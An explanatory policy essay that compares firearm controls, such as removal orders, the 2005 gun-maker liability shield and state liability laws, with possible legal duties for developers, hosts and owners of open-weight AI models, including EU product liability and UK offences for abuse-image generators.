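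Using the synthetic control method, Rochford and Ashok found that shootings fell in Massachusetts and Rhode Island after their removal-order laws took effect but didn't clearly change in Florida, Oregon, Vermont or Washington. In the other four states, the comparison was too poor to interpret. The two declines were so large that they suspect something besides the orders contributed. Removal orders probably prevent some suicides, but nobody has shown that they reduce homicides.

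### Suspending someone's access to a model

A host or closed developer can suspend a customer much faster than a court can disarm a gun owner, because it sees the customer's requests and can cut off access in seconds without a judge. The customer may still open another account.

A company cannot switch off a private copy of a model, but a court can still order a named person not to use certain software. In February 2024, an English court barred a man convicted of making indecent images of children from using AI image generators without police permission. The order named Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that runs on a home computer. Police can enforce such an order because they already monitor people convicted of sexual offences and can inspect their devices.

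Ordering people to delete a model works for a small number whom the authorities already know, but it would not work as a general way of removing models from dangerous users. A gun removal order also blocks new purchases, because the person will fail a dealer's background check, but someone who has to delete a model can download it again without a check. RAND's findings on domestic violence suggest that such gaps matter, since the evidence for bans on gun possession is stronger where the law also makes people hand over their guns.

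### The 2005 shield for gun makers

In the late 1990s, US cities and victims began suing gun companies over crimes committed with their products. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against makers and sellers over someone else's criminal use of a gun. The main exceptions are for:

- a seller who hands a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or whose violation of a safety law counts as negligence
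- a company that transfers a gun with reasonable cause to believe the recipient will use it in a serious crime
- a gun with a defect, unless someone fired it in the course of a deliberate crime
- a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation leads to the harm

The last of these, known as the predicate exception, has produced the most important cases. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut sued Remington, the maker of the rifle, under a state law against unfair marketing. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

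Mexico tried to use the same exception. The country has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 permits a year, but its government says up to 90 percent of the guns found at crime scenes come from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American makers, arguing that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers and designed some guns to appeal to cartels. Mexico argued that this made the makers accomplices to the illegal sales, which violate gun law.

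The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against gun makers in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an accomplice must take some active step to help a crime and must want it to succeed. An ordinary merchant doesn't become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods, and an omission, such as failing to supervise dealers, is rarely enough. Mexico also hadn't identified the dealers it accused, and the makers sold to wholesalers rather than directly to dealers.

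Kagan contrasted two earlier cases. In the 1940s, a mail-order pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, at least 150 times what an ordinary doctor bought. It offered him discounts and kept selling to him after officials warned it, and the Court upheld its conviction. In 2023, the Court dismissed a suit that accused Twitter and other social media companies of helping the terrorist group ISIS. It did so because the companies had only offered ISIS the same service as everyone else and failed to remove the group.

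### State laws that reopen the courts

Some states have written laws to fit the predicate exception. New York's 2021 law forbids gun companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. It also requires "reasonable controls" against theft, straw purchases and sales to people who cannot legally have guns. The state, cities and anyone harmed by a violation can sue, as the New York Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains. At least nine states have passed such laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits* (2026).

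The gun industry argues that these laws revive the suits Congress meant to stop and threaten companies with "crushing liability" for other people's crimes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge to the New York law. That leaves in place an appeals court ruling that at least some uses of the law are compatible with the federal shield, though a company can still argue that the shield blocks a particular suit. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already used the law to sue makers of ghost guns.

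Nobody has measured whether these laws reduce shootings. Their most likely benefit is giving companies a financial reason to watch the few dealers who sell most crime guns.

### Suing the developer of a released model

AI developers are in roughly the legal position gun makers were in before 2005. No federal law shields them, so a victim can sue for negligence or over a defective product without first finding an exception. The reasoning in the Mexico case still helps them defend against claims that they were accomplices. A developer that publishes a general model, knowing that some people will misuse it, is more like Twitter than the pharmacy, but one that sells a version built for hacking and helps customers use it would be closer to the pharmacy.

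Ordinary negligence claims face other obstacles. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, list several:

- Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses.
- Open licences nearly always disclaim responsibility for harm.
- A developer can argue that it had no control over what strangers did with the file, so its release wasn't the legal cause of the harm.
- Once many people have altered and shared a model, the victim may be unable to show whose version did the damage.

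Some researchers conclude that publishing the weights of a dangerous model may carry the least legal risk, even though nobody can reverse it. But publishing safety tests gives victims' lawyers evidence. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer to release the weights and keep the tests secret, which is the opposite of what the public needs.

Some of these defences are weaker than they look. A licence binds the people who accept it, not a hospital whose network an attacker shuts down, and the rule on financial losses doesn't apply if a patient dies. The causation argument is the strongest, especially where a criminal deliberately removed a model's safeguards. But courts can hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, and developers know that people remove safeguards.

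A mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. She also sued Google, which she accused of contributing to the underlying technology. A federal judge in Florida let the suit proceed against both companies in May 2025, but the parties settled in January 2026, before a trial could determine who was responsible.

European law is clearer. A directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product, so people who suffer injury or property damage from a defect won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for harm caused by the software's defects. A free model from a large company is a harder case, because the company may publish the weights to attract customers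 to its paid services, which could count as a commercial activity.

US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. A bill from Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective design and inadequate warnings. One from Cynthia Lummis, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they published technical details of their models. Lummis's bill is closer to the gun makers' shield, but unlike that shield, it makes protection conditional on disclosure.

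### Would liability end volunteer release?

Supporters of open models fear that liability would stop people from sharing them. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model for free can't buy insurance against everything strangers might do with it, and one lawsuit could be ruinous even if the student won. Universities and small companies might also stop publishing. Large developers would be better able to pay, so liability could leave them as the only ones in the market.

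This is a good argument against making everyone who publishes a model pay for all later harm. It is much weaker against requiring only commercial developers of the most capable models to test before release. Those companies aren't volunteers, and they can afford to test. As with converted models, a court could then ask whether the company tested properly and acted on the results.

A duty on open-weight developers would have to end at release, or cover only things they can still do afterward, such as publishing a warning. Nobel and colleagues note that California's vetoed bill SB 1047 included monitoring and other duties after release that an open-weight developer couldn't carry out. Rules like that would in effect ban open release without lawmakers openly deciding to ban it.

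### Models that are illegal to own

Liability leaves the model itself legal, but Britain has gone further for one kind of model. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers any program or electronic file "made or adapted" for that purpose, which can include a fine-tuned model or a small add-on file. It does not cover a general image model, even if a user could misuse it.

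Parliament was still debating the bill in early 2026, so prosecutors have had little time to use it, and it is too early to know whether the new offence deters anyone. Courts had already punished people for the images themselves. In October 2024 a judge in Bolton jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. The new offence would let police act before someone makes an image, and would cover people who build and sell such models but never keep the pictures.

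A ban on possession creates a problem for people who test models, because checking whether a model can produce illegal images may involve making one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let approved AI developers and child-protection groups run such tests.

This offence is easier to justify than most bans on software because a model built for this purpose has no lawful use for ordinary people. A model built to find security flaws can be used lawfully, for example by someone a company hires to attack its network and report the weaknesses. Older British laws deal with such tools by looking at the supplier's state of mind. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply a program knowing that it is designed for fraud, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply one believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Both could apply to a seller of WormGPT,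 a tool for writing malicious software and phishing emails that was built on the open-weight model GPT-J.

The second law shows why this approach is hard to extend. Anyone who publishes a capable model could believe that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. A supply offence for cyber models should therefore require that the person adapted or advertised the model for crime, which would leave general releases to the rules on testing.

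### Duties that need a known holder

| Duty | Must the authorities know who has the item? | Who it can reach with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage or configuration | Only to inspect before harm occurs | Businesses, and few home users |
| Removal or suspension | Yes | Account holders, and people already under court supervision |
| Maker's liability | No | Developers with a name and assets |
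| Ban on supply | No, because suppliers have to advertise | Hosts, sellers and people who upload models |
| Ban on possession | In practice, yes | Mostly people whose devices police search for another reason |

Duties on makers and suppliers therefore carry over best from firearms to open-weight models, because publishing a model is a public act. But these duties can still be hard to enforce. An American court can order a Chinese laboratory to pay damages, but the plaintiff may collect nothing if the laboratory has no assets in the United States. The person who removed a model's safeguards may be known only by a username. In those cases, the company hosting the model is usually the only one a court can reach.
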